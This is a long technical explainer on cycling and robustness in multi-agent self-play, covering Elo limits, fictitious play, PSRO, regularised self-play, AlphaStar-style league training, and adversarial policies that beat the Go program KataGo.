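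Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022), in *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive*, found less cycling when they used only pairs of players who had played each other many times. Their data included 4.7 million Lichess games in which one player was rated at least 2400 and the other at least 2200. They prove that any table of results, expressed as log odds, is a sum of disc games, of which at most one is transitive. The largest disc game fitted to the data was fully transitive once they kept only pairs with more than 80 games. StarCraft II tournament results looked less transitive than chess, even with more than 200 games per pair. Smaller cyclic components could still exist in both games, and the chess data provide little evidence about ordinary players.

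Bertrand and colleagues also show that a poor fit to Elo does not prove that a game has cycles. Suppose player 1 beats players 2 and 3 55% of the time each, and player 2 beats player 3 95% of the time. This game has no cycle, but if all pairs play equally often, Elo ranks player 2 above player 1 because player 2 wins more games overall. Ratings can still be useful when their assumptions fail. *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (2025) finds that real game results do not fit the Elo model and that their patterns change over time, but Elo still predicts them well.

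### Why chess and Go programs still improve

If cycles shrink among the strongest policies, self-play can make progress there even though the game as a whole contains vast cycles. Cycles tend to shrink this way in chess and Go because both players see the whole board and take turns, so each game has a deterministic policy that nobody can beat on average over both colours. In rock-paper-scissors and many games with hidden information, a player must randomise to be unexploitable, and Balduzzi and colleagues note that such games often have strategic cycles.

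Search also helps, because a program that looks ahead avoids many weak policies from the start and so starts higher up the spinning top, where there are fewer cycles. Czarnecki and colleagues make the same argument for well-chosen network architectures and for imitating human games before self-play begins. They suggest that the higher a program starts, the less its training must do to handle cycles. Programs that start lower may need a pool of opponents or a form of regularisation.

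This explanation fits the evidence, but it remains a hypothesis for full-sized chess and Go. The nine-game study used small boards, and the records of human games contain only policies that people play. As Balduzzi and colleagues point out, an agent that seems inferior may belong to a cycle whose other members nobody has seen. In the earlier example, A and B alone form a transitive game, and the cycle appears only when C joins.

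The same can happen over a whole training run. Bertrand and colleagues prove that a finite set of agents in the disc game is fully transitive if they all lie on one side of some line through the centre. The learner's starting version and its first 31 successors meet this condition, so games among them would rank them in perfect order, with the newest on top, however many they played. Version 32 then loses to the starting version, which completes a cycle through all 33. Tests among a program's own versions therefore cannot rule out a cycle, and superhuman Go programs have lost to opponents that researchers trained specifically to beat them.

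## Opponent pools and regularised self-play

One remedy for cycling is to train each version against all earlier versions instead of only the last, which requires a pool of opponents. Another is to add a penalty to the learning rule that makes the learner converge, so it can keep playing against its current copy.

### Fictitious play

George W. Brown proposed fictitious play in 1951 as a way to solve games. In each round, a player chooses a best response to the average of all past play. The table compares this with responding only to the latest version, when each player plays rock-paper-scissors against a copy of itself. Both players start with rock, and the fictitious player breaks ties by choosing the move it has used least.

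| Round | Response to the latest version | Response to the average | Rock, paper, scissors so far (fictitious play) | Exploitability of that average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | Rock | 100%, 0%, 0% | 1 |
| 2 | Paper | Paper | 50%, 50%, 0% | 1/2 |
| 3 | Scissors | Paper | 33%, 67%, 0% | 1/3 |
| 4 | Rock | Scissors | 25%, 50%, 25% | 1/4 |
| 5 | Paper | Scissors | 20%, 40%, 40% | 1/5 |
| 6 | Scissors | Scissors | 17%, 33%, 50% | 1/6 |
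| 7 | Rock | Rock | 29%, 29%, 43% | 1/7 |
| 8 | Paper | Rock | 38%, 25%, 38% | 1/8 |
| 9 | Scissors | Rock | 44%, 22%, 33% | 1/9 |
| 10 | Rock | Paper | 40%, 30%, 30% | 1/10 |
| 11 | Paper | Paper | 36%, 36%, 27% | 1/11 |
| 12 | Scissors | Paper | 33%, 42%, 25% | 1/12 |

After 120 rounds, the fictitious player has chosen rock 40 times, paper 41 times and scissors 39 times. How quickly it approaches an even mix depends on how it breaks ties. If it stays with its current move when moves are tied, it repeats each move for longer and longer, and the exploitability after 1,000 rounds is 0.026 instead of 0.001.

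The three-step cycle in the second column also averages one third of each move, but only because the game is symmetric. If a win with rock is worth 2 points instead of 1, the equilibrium is to play rock a quarter of the time, paper half the time and scissors a quarter of the time. The best responses don't change, so the cycle still averages one third of each move, and an opponent who always plays rock earns 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3 of a point per game against that average. The average of fictitious play does approach the new equilibrium. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that it approaches an equilibrium in every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many moves.

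Only the average improves, since the policy chosen in any single round is still one predictable move. To play the average, a program draws one past version at the start of each game and keeps it until the end. Averaging the versions' probabilities at each position gives the wrong result. Suppose a poker pool contains two versions in equal numbers. One raises 90% of the time and folds if the opponent raises again, while the other raises 10% of the time and never folds. Once the program has raised and the opponent has raised again, the first version is nine times as likely to be the one playing, so the average policy folds 90% of the time, whereas averaging the probabilities at that position would give 50%.

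### Neural versions

The simplest neural version of fictitious play trains the current network against randomly chosen snapshots of its past. *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (2017) reports a test with simulated four-legged robots racing to a goal. When each robot trained against the latest version of its opponent, one became better early in training and the other never caught up. Training against random old versions was more stable and produced more robust policies. This method only roughly approximates fictitious play, because the network takes a few gradient steps against each opponent instead of finding a best response to all of them.

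Heinrich and Silver (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games*, store the average in a network instead of a pool. Their method, neural fictitious self-play, builds on an earlier algorithm called fictitious self-play, which uses reinforcement learning to find best responses and supervised learning to average them. Each agent has two networks and two memories:

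- The best-response network learns by reinforcement learning from a memory of recent games against the other agents.
- The average network learns to imitate the agent's own past best responses, which a second memory stores.

If the agents always played their average policies, they would never produce the best-response moves that the average network has to imitate. Each agent therefore plays its best response in a small share of games, 10% in the main experiment, and its average policy in the rest.

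The second memory must represent the whole of training, so it uses reservoir sampling, which gives every past move the same chance of remaining in it. When Heinrich and Silver kept only the most recent moves, training diverged. With the full method, exploitability fell to 0.06 in Leduc hold'em, a poker game with a six-card deck. An exact version of fictitious play typically needs about 1,000 rounds to reach that level.

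### Choosing opponents from a payoff table

Fictitious play gives every past version the same weight, even the random play at the start. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, let the results between versions determine the weights. Their algorithm is called policy-space response oracles, or PSRO:

1. Start with a pool that contains one random policy for each player.
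2. Play the policies in the pool against each other and record the average results in a payoff table.
3. Treat the table as a small game in which each move is a choice of policy, and compute a mixture over the pool, for example a Nash equilibrium.
4. Use reinforcement learning to train a new policy against opponents drawn from this mixture. The opponents and their weights stay fixed, so the learner faces a stationary environment.
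5. Add the new policy to the pool and return to step 2.

Different mixtures in step 3 give several older methods. Equal weights give fictitious play, and putting all the weight on the latest policy gives the three-step cycle in the table above. An equilibrium mixture gives the double oracle algorithm, which H. Brendan McMahan and colleagues introduced in 2003.

In rock-paper-scissors, double oracle starts with a pool containing only rock and adds paper. The equilibrium of this two-policy pool is to always play paper, since paper beats rock. The best response to paper is scissors, which completes the pool, and the new equilibrium plays each move one third of the time. No policy beats this mixture, so the algorithm stops.

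This short run also shows two weaknesses. First, the algorithm had to find every move in the game, and Lanctot and colleagues note that in the worst case it may have to list every strategy. Second, the payoff table can be misleading. With only rock and paper in the pool, nothing in the table beats paper, yet paper's exploitability in the full game is 1, the maximum. If reinforcement learning had not found scissors, the algorithm would have stopped there.

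Lanctot and colleagues also warn that a policy trained against an equilibrium mixture may play badly in situations that the mixture never reaches. They therefore give every policy in the pool a minimum probability. Another problem is that the payoff table grows quickly with the number of players. With 100 policies per player, it has 10,000 entries for two players and a million for three. A parallel version of the algorithm avoids storing the table by training a fixed number of policies at once, each against slightly outdated copies of the others.

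### Playing to one's strengths

A pool can stop growing too early when each new policy is trained to respond to the pool's equilibrium. In the disc game, three weak policies that beat each other in a cycle, like rock, paper and scissors, already have a mixture that no new policy can beat. The pool therefore never acquires the stronger versions near the edge of the disc, which win more reliably against a predictable opponent.

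Balduzzi and colleagues address this with the rectified Nash response. Every policy with positive weight in the equilibrium trains a successor, but only against the pool members that it beats or ties. Rock, for example, trains against scissors and becomes better at beating scissors. Training rock against paper would make rock more like scissors, and the three policies would move closer together.

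Balduzzi and colleagues compared methods on Colonel Blotto and differentiable Lotto by letting each method's population choose its best mixture against another's. The rectified method beat self-play, fictitious play and the ordinary equilibrium response in both games, over a wide range of training budgets. The budgets counted only the training of new policies, not the games needed to fill in the payoff table. They also note that the method can fail by filling the pool with specialists if every policy has some narrow trick that works against only one opponent.

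### How large a pool needs to be

Czarnecki and colleagues prove that training with a pool of fixed size converges if the pool is large enough. They simplify the spinning top into layers, so that every policy beats all those in lower layers and cycles exist only within a layer. In each round, the algorithm finds a policy that beats every member of the pool and replaces one member with it. If at least one member is above the widest layer, training converges as long as the pool has at least as many members as there are policies in the highest layer that any member occupies. If all members start below the widest layer, the pool must be at least as large as that layer.

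Suppose, for example, that rock, paper and scissors form one layer and a fourth policy beats all three. With only one policy in the pool, training can cycle through the lower layer forever. This cycling stops once the pool contains all three, because only the fourth policy beats every member. Similarly, in games without neat layers, if the pool contains a whole Nash cluster, any policy that beats all its members belongs to a better cluster.

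The condition helps explain why pools work but is of little use for choosing their size. Measuring the widest layer would require searching the entire game tree, which would be enough to solve the game directly. In Go, a single layer would have to contain the entire cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ policies, so a real pool can meet the condition only if at least one member starts above the widest layer.

The other major drawback is training time, since every new policy requires a full run of reinforcement learning. Fictitious play can be slow even when its best responses are exact. In *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (2025), Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues ran it on a version of tic-tac-toe in which players cannot see each other's marks and lose their turn if they choose an occupied square. After 512 rounds, the exploitability of fictitious play was still 0.29.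 A form of counterfactual regret minimisation, which applies a no-regret algorithm separately at each decision, reached 0.0004 in the same number of rounds.

### Making the latest policy converge

Regularised self-play changes the learner's objective instead of its opponents. The new objective penalises the learner for moving away from a reference policy, such as one that chooses every move with equal probability.

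Rock-paper-scissors shows why this stops the circling. Without a penalty, multiplicative weights keep the product r × p × s constant. If the reference is uniform and the penalty has strength α, the logarithm of the product changes at the rate

α × [−log(r × p × s) − 3H]

H is the entropy, a measure of how random the policy is. The first term in the brackets is at least 3 log 3, and 3H is at most 3 log 3, so the rate is positive everywhere except at the uniform policy. The product therefore rises until it reaches 1/27, where all three probabilities are one third. The latest policy itself converges without averaging.

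In most games the uniform policy is not an equilibrium, so the penalty also pulls the learner away from the right answer. DeepNash, a program for the board game Stratego, solves this by updating the reference. Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, call its algorithm Regularised Nash Dynamics. It repeats three steps:

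1. **Change the rewards.** A player who chooses action a with probability π(a), where the reference has π_ref(a), pays η log[π(a) / π_ref(a)] to the opponent. The game remains zero-sum because one player's payment is the other's gain.
2. **Learn until the policies settle.** The changed game has a single resting point, and the learning process always moves towards it.
3. **Update the reference.** The resting point becomes the new reference policy.

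Perolat and colleagues demonstrate this with matching pennies, in which one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ. Both reference policies start at 99.9% heads, and η is 0.2. At the first resting point, the players choose heads about 90% and 26% of the time. Solving the same equations again gives 47% and 39% at the second resting point and 48% and 50% at the third, close to the equilibrium of 50% each. The algorithm needs to store only one old policy at a time, which it uses as a reference instead of an opponent.

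Magnetic mirror descent turns the same idea into a simple update. Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria, and Two-Player Zero-Sum…*, define the next policy as the π that maximises

E_{a∼π}[q(a)] − α KL(π, ρ) − (1/η) KL(π, πₜ)

Here q(a) is the value of action a against the current opponent, and KL measures how much two policies differ. The second term pulls the policy towards a reference ρ, called the magnet. The third keeps it close to the current policy πₜ, so η acts as a step size. The formula for the new policy is

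πₜ₊₁(a) ∝ [πₜ(a) × ρ(a)^(αη) × e^(ηq(a))]^(1/(1+αη))

Sokota and colleagues prove that if η is at most α/L², where L is the largest payoff in the game, the bound on the distance to the resting point is divided by 1 + ηα at each step. Gradient descent-ascent, a closely related method without the magnet, cycles or diverges at any step size.

With a uniform magnet, the resting point is a quantal response equilibrium, in which players choose better moves more often but still make mistakes. In the game where a win with rock is worth 2, setting α to 0.2 gives 29% rock, 49% paper and 22% scissors, with an exploitability of 0.065. Halving α lowers the exploitability to 0.034 but also halves the largest permitted step, so the number of steps that guarantees a thousandfold reduction in distance rises from about 700 to 2,800.

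One compromise is to start with a strong penalty and weaken it, or to let the magnet follow the current policy. In small games, both variants did about as well as counterfactual regret minimisation, or better. However, *NashDreamer* (2026) notes that magnetic mirror descent has no known convergence results when the magnet moves or the penalty shrinks.

### Pools and penalties compared

Rudolph and colleagues suspected that ordinary policy-gradient methods already contain what makes magnetic mirror descent work. PPO, the best-known of these methods, limits the size of each update and usually includes an entropy bonus that acts much like a uniform magnet. They tested seven algorithms on five hidden-information games small enough to calculate exploitability exactly. For each algorithm and game, they tried 50 settings, then reran the best five with ten new random seeds. The experiment took 7,000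 training runs of 10 million steps each.

PPO, its variant PPG, and magnetic mirror descent performed best and were roughly equal. Neural fictitious self-play and DeepNash's algorithm sometimes matched them but usually did worse. PSRO did poorly in most games. In the four board games, its median exploitability across settings was between 0.99 and 1, where 1 is the maximum. Training each new policy for longer made PSRO's results worse, perhaps because the fixed budget then allowed fewer policies.

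PPO may have had a poor reputation in such games because its entropy bonus was set too low. The best values were between 0.05 and 0.2, while popular libraries use 0 to 0.01 by default. In an earlier comparison, Sokota and colleagues ran PPO with a library's default settings, which set the bonus to zero, and its exploitability did not fall reliably.

These results don't rule out opponent pools. Four of the five games are similar, and the experiment included only the original version of PSRO, which has dozens of successors. Preliminary runs suggested that all the algorithms would have kept improving after 10 million steps. Samuel Sokota, who co-developed magnetic mirror descent, co-wrote the paper, but the team published its code and the results of every run.

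There is also evidence from Stratego, a much larger game in which each player secretly arranges 40 pieces in one of more than 10³³ possible ways. In 2022 DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked games on the Gravon website, which put it third in the site's all-time ranking. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) then presented Ataraxos, which beat Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player in history, with 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss. Ataraxos trained for a week on 16 Nvidia H100 chips, at roughly 1/500 of DeepNash's computing cost and with 1/30 as many games.

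Ataraxos learns by playing its current self, without averaging policies. It starts with a strong penalty and large updates, then reduces both. The program stayed weak if the penalty fell too slowly. If it fell too fast, the program improved quickly at first but then lost its randomness, stopped learning and often became easy to exploit. The match does not isolate the effect of this training because Ataraxos, unlike DeepNash, also searches before each move.

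*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) used plain policy-gradient self-play to train an agent for *Generals.io*, a strategy game in which players see only part of the map. After seven days of training on four GPUs, the agent beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. The best agent used a running average of the network's weights over training, so some averaging was useful even without a pool. Niemeijer knew that Ataraxos would not adapt and had three weeks to look for weaknesses, but 20 games gave him far less chance to find them than an opponent trained for millions of games would have.

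## League training with exploiters

In a pool of only past versions of the learner, no opponent has trained specifically to find the learner's weaknesses. League training adds opponents that do this, called exploiters, while the learner can still correct its flaws. The best-known league produced AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for StarCraft II, a game in which two players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time, seeing only what is near their own units. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes the league and tests several of its parts.

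### Main agents and exploiters

StarCraft players choose one of three races, Terran, Protoss or Zerg, which have different units and call for different strategies. For each race, AlphaStar's league had one main agent, one main exploiter and two league exploiters, making 12 learners in total. Only the main agents were meant to play humans. All 12 started from networks trained to imitate human games, and each regularly added a snapshot of itself to the league. After 44 days of training on 32 TPU chips per learner, the league had almost 900 members.

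| | Main agent | Main exploiter | League exploiter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponents | 35% current main agents; 50% any snapshot in the league; 15% old main agents it can no longer beat and past main exploiters | Current main agents, and sometimes their snapshots | Any snapshot in the league |
| Adds a snapshot | Every 2 billion steps | On beating all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps | On beating every league member in over 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps |
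| Returns to the human-imitating policy | Never | After every snapshot | After a quarter of its snapshots, at random |

Each learner processed about 50,000 steps a second, so 2 billion steps took about 11 hours.

A main exploiter looks for a best response to the current main agents. It starts out much weaker than they are, and it would learn little from losing almost every game. So if it wins fewer than 20% of its games against them, it plays half its games against older snapshots of the main agents, mostly those near its own level.

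Exploiters do not have to be good all-round players. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) compares them to friends who help a player practise by exposing flaws instead of trying to beat everyone. A main exploiter's strategy may fail against every other opponent, but once its snapshot is in the league, the main agents keep playing against it until they learn to beat it. League exploiters look for strategies that no member of the league can beat. No main exploiter trains against them, so their strategies can have large weaknesses.

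The resets are meant to keep the exploiters varied. An exploiter that continued from its last success would probably refine the same trick, while one that restarts from the human-imitating policy can turn to any opening humans use. The main agents never reset because they have to retain their counters to all the tricks so far.

The league's designers made the main agent's environment respond to the agent's weaknesses. As in ordinary self-play, however, the agent's learning rule does not account for that response.

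### Prioritised fictitious self-play

Fictitious play wastes many games on snapshots that the learner almost always beats, so AlphaStar's league used prioritised fictitious self-play instead. Learner A meets snapshot B with probability

f(P[A beats B]) / Σ_C f(P[A beats C])

where the sum runs over all candidate snapshots C, and f turns a win rate x into a weight. The default is f_hard(x) = (1 − x)^p, which favours the opponents that beat the learner most often. A larger p makes this preference stronger, and p = 0 gives fictitious play. Main exploiters, and main agents that are struggling, use f_var(x) = x(1 − x), which favours opponents of about equal strength.

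Suppose the pool has three snapshots, which the learner beats in 90%, 50% and 20% of games. With f_hard and p = 1, the weights are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.8. They add up to 1.4, so the learner meets the hardest opponent in 0.8/1.4 = 57% of its games.

| Learner's win rate against the snapshot | 90% | 50% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious play | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| f_hard, p = 1 | 7% | 36% | 57% |
| f_hard, p = 2 | 1% | 28% | 71% |
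| f_var | 18% | 50% | 32% |

The weighting matters most when a single exploiter joins a large pool. If the learner beats each of 99 snapshots 90% of the time and one exploiter 20% of the time, fictitious play gives the exploiter 1% of the games, so the learner could ignore it and still have a high average win rate. With f_hard and p = 2, the exploiter gets 39% of the games until the learner improves against it. Vinyals and colleagues describe this as a smooth approximation to maximising the worst result instead of the average.

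### What the ablations measured

An ablation removes or replaces one part of a system to see how much it contributes. Vinyals and colleagues ran theirs on one map, with Protoss against Protoss, for 10 billion steps. That is about a twentieth of what a main agent received in the full run. They first varied the members of the league:

| League | Elo of the main agents | Relative population performance |
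|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1,540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1,693 | 35% |
| With both kinds of exploiter | 1,824 | 62% |

Relative population performance is the expected result when two leagues play each other, each using its equilibrium mixture of members. A high score means a league can exploit its rival without being very exploitable itself. Both kinds of exploiter raised both measures.

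The second comparison used only main agents and varied how they chose opponents. To measure forgetting, the researchers took each agent's lowest win rate against any of its past versions and averaged this over training.

| Opponents | Elo | Lowest win rate against past versions |
|---|---|---|
| Fictitious self-play | 1,143 | 69% |
| Prioritised fictitious self-play | 1,273 | 70% |
| Current self only | 1,519 | 46% |
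| Half current self, half prioritised | 1,540 | 71% |

Training only against its current self gave the agent almost the highest rating, but it lost more than half its games against at least one earlier version. Adding the pool of earlier versions fixed most of this forgetting without making the agent weaker. Prioritising opponents raised the rating by 130 points over plain fictitious self-play but made almost no difference to forgetting.

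These results are weaker evidence about robustness to new opponents. The Elo ratings come from games against 17 agents trained to follow particular human strategies, plus 20 early main agents and 20 early league exploiters from the full run. A main agent that trained with league exploiters therefore faced some test opponents similar to those it had trained with. Relative population performance describes a whole league, while a human faces a single main agent. Each rating is based on 11,000 games, so it is precise for the agents tested, but it does not show how much the result would change if the training were repeated.

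In the full run, the main agents improved steadily against the 17 strategy-following agents, which never took part in the league's training. Vinyals and colleagues also counted rock-paper-scissors cycles, in which each of three agents beat the next at least 70% of the time. They found about 3 million cycles that involved an exploiter and only about 200 among main agents alone. The larger number of exploiters explains only a small part of this difference. If each main agent stored about 90 snapshots, roughly one in 16,000 groups of three main-agent snapshots formed a cycle, compared with one in 40 groups that included an exploiter.

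The main exploiters did worse as the run went on, which Vinyals and colleagues took as a sign that the main agents were becoming more robust. But the exploiters' results would also have declined if they had become worse at finding the remaining weaknesses.

AlphaStar then played anonymously on the game's official server and ranked above 99.8% of active players. The final version played 30 games with each race. Vinyals and colleagues note that results under these conditions do not directly measure how well people could exploit it in repeated games. The published games do show some signs of weakness. *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) reports that grandmasters easily beat AlphaStar with uncommon strategies such as the cannon rush, in which a player builds cannons near the opponent's base early in the game. A cannon rush was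 also among the 17 test strategies, so progress against those strategies as a group did not protect AlphaStar from humans who used this one.

### Human games as a source of variety

An agent trained only by self-play is unlikely to discover many of StarCraft's strategies. Suppose it has learned to fight with ground units. If it builds aircraft, it will at first use them badly and lose more often, so it learns to avoid building them before it learns to use them well. DeepMind describes a vicious circle in which agents abandon strategies that are slow to learn, and those strategies then seem even less effective.

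AlphaStar used 971,000 human games to counter this, in three ways:

- **Starting point.** Every learner began as a network that imitated human players.
- **Penalty.** Throughout training, a learner paid a penalty when its action probabilities moved away from those of the imitating network. Regularised self-play uses a similar penalty to make the policy converge, but here the purpose was to keep human strategies in use.
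- **Assigned strategies.** In some games, a main agent received a summary of the strategy from a randomly chosen human game, including the first 20 units and buildings. It earned extra reward for following this plan.

The ablations suggest that AlphaStar, which did not learn the game from scratch, gained more from human data than from exploiters. Without any human data, the main agent's rating was 149. Imitation alone reached 936, and reinforcement learning from that starting point added only 84 points. Adding the penalty raised the rating to 1,400, and the assigned strategies raised it to 1,540. The two kinds of exploiter together added another 284 points.

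### Smaller leagues and stronger exploiters

Han and colleagues at Tencent found that AlphaStar's design did not work as well with fewer resources. Their copy of the league had one main agent, two main exploiters and two league exploiters, all playing Zerg, and generated games at 1/73 of AlphaStar's speed. The main agent kept improving, but in several repeated runs it settled within days on one of two early attacks. The whole league used only a narrow range of units.

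Resetting the exploiters was part of the problem. At this speed, an exploiter would have needed more than ten days to train for as many steps between resets as in AlphaStar. With fewer steps, exploiters that restarted from the imitating network could hardly catch up with a main agent that never restarted, and the gap grew over time. The imitating network was also weaker than AlphaStar's, and games between two Zerg players offer less strategic variety.

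For TStarBot-X, Han and colleagues changed where the exploiters start. They retrained the imitating network on six sets of human games, each featuring a particular unit or strategy, and started some exploiters from the resulting networks. Other exploiters resumed from an earlier exploiter that won between 20% and 50% of its games against the main agent, so they had less catching up to do. In week-long tests, these changes produced more varied exploiters and a more robust main agent, although the league as a whole was only slightly stronger. The final agent won 35 of 36 games against players ranked master or grandmaster, but it also used hand-written rules and an extra penalty for changing too quickly, so the new exploiters were not the only reason for its success.

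Lack of variety also appeared outside the small league. Han and colleagues examined AlphaStar's published games and found that its Zerg agent used the same four unit types in all its matches against other Zerg players.

Huang and colleagues, also at Tencent, trained their own copy of AlphaStar's league and found that its exploiters gradually lost the ability to beat the main agent. They suspected that searching freely for a weakness becomes too hard once the main agent is strong. In their system, ROA-Star, most exploiters therefore receive a strategy to follow until their next reset, drawn from a set of 193 human strategies. At each reset, an exploiter takes one of three forms:

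- With 20% probability, it searches freely, as in AlphaStar.
- With 30% probability, it starts from the current main agent's weights and practises one of the strategies with which the main agent wins most. It looks for weaknesses in how the main agent controls its units.
- With 50% probability, it starts from the imitating network and practises a strategy that the main agent follows poorly. It looks for plans that the main agent has not explored.

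Huang and colleagues trained ROA-Star and a copy of AlphaStar for ten days with equal computing power, then tested each main agent against every member of both leagues. The AlphaStar copy won 70.2% of its games on average but only 1% against its hardest opponent. ROA-Star won 84.1% on average and 44% against its hardest opponent. The improvement can't be attributed to the exploiters alone, because ROA-Star's agents also learned to predict the opponent's hidden strategy and earned rewards for useful scouting.

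Huang and colleagues also tested repeated play, which AlphaStar's evaluation had not covered. After 50 days of training, ROA-Star played 20 games against each of three professionals, who could study replays between games. It drew two series 10–10 and won the third 12–8. Its win rate was highest at the start and fell as the professionals learned more about it, but none found a strategy that beat it consistently.

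### Pools without exploiters

OpenAI Five used a much simpler mix of opponents, the 80–20 split between its current and past selves. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) explains that the past versions were there to prevent strategy collapse, in which an agent needs only a few strategies to beat its latest version and forgets how to play against anything else. Each past version i has a quality score qᵢ, and versions with higher scores appear more often. Whenever the current agent beats version i, the score changes to

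qᵢ − η / (N pᵢ)

where N is the number of past versions, pᵢ is the probability of drawing version i, and η is 0.01. Dividing by pᵢ makes up for rare meetings: a version that appears half as often loses twice as much score per defeat. When the agent improves quickly, old versions soon drop out of use. When progress is slow, it faces a wider range of them.

OpenAI Five's training method resembles prioritised fictitious self-play because it favours opponents that can still beat the agent. But every opponent is a past or present version of that same agent, so it never has to defend against a strategy that no version has tried. OpenAI Five's success does not show that exploiters are unnecessary in StarCraft, because the games differ and OpenAI Five played a version of Dota 2 that allowed only some of the playable characters.

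A comparison of training methods in the fighting game Street Fighter gave mixed results for league training. *Reinforcement Learning: From Algorithms to Foundation Models* (Ding, 2026) reports that the best league-trained agent for the left-hand player had an Elo rating of 1,682, compared with 1,262 for policy-space response oracles and 1,079 for fictitious self-play. For the right-hand player, league training reached 1,503, slightly below the 1,517 of policy-space response oracles, and the game's own computer opponent was rated above both at 1,541. The league also trained for almost four times as many steps as policy-space response oracles, so its lead on the left may be partly due to the extra training.

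A league can also be useful without any exploiters. In *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026) trained drones to race each other at up to 22 metres a second. The learner drew opponents from its own snapshots with 75% probability and otherwise from a fixed league of 20 policies. Four of these had learned to fly as fast as possible without seeing other drones. The other 16 were snapshots of four agents that had trained together, each with its own network. When drawing from its own snapshots, the learner favoured recent ones, choosing the k-th oldest with probability proportional to k^0.9. With 55 snapshots, the newest appears in 3.4% of these draws and the oldest in about 0.1%.

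The fixed policies expose the learner to behaviour that its own snapshots lack. When four copies of a policy trained alone raced each other, they chose the same line and collided at the first gate 85% of the time. The agents that trained together almost never collided with one another, but they completed only about 60% of the course on average when each raced copies of itself. Policies trained against their own snapshots, with or without the fixed league, completed about 90% of the course in four-drone races. The fixed league helped more as the number of drones rose beyond the four used in training, although completion still fell to 56% with eight drones.

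In 64,000 simulated races with mixed opponents, the league-trained policies completed more of the course than those from any other method. Their average lap took 4.96 seconds, compared with 5.06 for policies trained only against their own snapshots. The opponents in this test came from the same training methods as the fixed league, which gave the league-trained policies an advantage. In real races, three league-trained drones flew against Marvin Schaepper, a five-time Swiss champion. The drones completed 92% of the course on average and Schaepper 58%, but there were only four such races.

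## Exploitability: how superhuman self-play agents lose

AlphaStar's exploiters looked for weaknesses while the main agents could still learn to correct them. Researchers can run the same kind of search on a finished agent to estimate its exploitability. In 2022, researchers used this method to show that KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, loses almost every game to an opponent that human amateurs can beat.

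### Training an opponent against a frozen agent

The average payoff of an opponent trained against a frozen agent is a lower bound on the agent's exploitability. Suppose the payoff is the probability of winning minus ½, and the players take each colour equally often, so the value of the game is 0. If the opponent wins 97% of its games, the agent's exploitability is at least 0.47, out of a maximum of 0.5.

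An attacker's win rate gives only a lower bound on exploitability, so a failed attack is weak evidence that an agent is safe. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, trained several attackers against the same strengthened version of KataGo. With KataGo's search set to the same depth, one attacker won 4% of its games and another won 59%. If only the first had been trained, the network would have seemed almost safe. An attacker's progress during training is also hard to predict. The attacker that first beat KataGo's deep search made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days (days of work by one graphics chip), then abruptly found a strategy that worked.

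An attacker that wins less than half its games against the agent doesn't raise the lower bound on exploitability above zero, since a copy of the agent would win half. Such an attacker can still reveal a flaw if it is otherwise a poor player. Wang and colleagues therefore looked for a cycle in which the attacker beats the agent, the agent beats humans, and humans beat the attacker. This cycle shows that the attacker exploits a specific weakness and is not just a stronger player.

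The method works on other programs too. Wang and colleagues describe concurrent work in which another team trained an opponent against a replica of AlphaZero. The opponent won 90% of games when the replica did not search, and 65% when it ran 800 simulations per move. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that needs less computation. It searches for situations in which an agent goes wrong and does not train an opponent.

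Ratings do not reveal such flaws if they come from games against other versions of the same agent. If every version misjudges the same kind of position and none of them plays towards it, the mistake does not lower any version's rating. According to KataGo's public training site, its ratings, which are based on more than two million games, may be slightly inflated because the networks play only each other. The error can be much larger. Tseng and colleagues trained their own Go program, and as its rating rose during training, it also lost more often to an existing attacker.

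### The attack on KataGo

Wang and colleagues could query KataGo's network on any position but did not use its weights. Their attacker started as a small, randomly initialized network, so it first played early versions of KataGo. Whenever it won often enough, it moved on to a stronger version, and later to one that searched more deeply.

The first attacker exploited the rule that a game of Go ends when both players pass. It won 99.9% of its games against a version of KataGo that played without search, by inducing KataGo to pass while behind on points. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and the attacker lost every game.

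Wang and colleagues repeated the training against the patched program, and the second attacker found a different weakness. It won all 1,048 games against the patched KataGo when KataGo used no search. Against the original KataGo with 4,096 visits (search simulations) per move, it won 97.3% of 1,000 games. The researchers estimate that KataGo is superhuman above 128 visits. Even with 10 million visits, which take over an hour per move on a high-end home computer, KataGo lost 72% of 50 games. Training the attacker took about 14% as much computing power as training KataGo.

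The attacker plays Go badly. A novice on the research team beat it, and in more than 2,300 public games on the KGS server it ranked around 17 kyu, a beginner's level. KataGo, human amateurs and the attacker therefore form a rock-paper-scissors cycle. This fits poorly with the spinning-top hypothesis, which predicts few cycles among the strongest policies. In the layered version that Czarnecki and colleagues use for their proof about pools, all three players would have to be in the same layer, even though their general skill differs enormously.

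The attack also works on other superhuman programs that it was not trained against. The attacker won 6.1% of 132 games against Leela Zero and 3.5% of 142 games against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but even the best humans almost never beat either program. The attacker was also at a disadvantage because its search still predicted KataGo's replies rather than those of its actual opponent.

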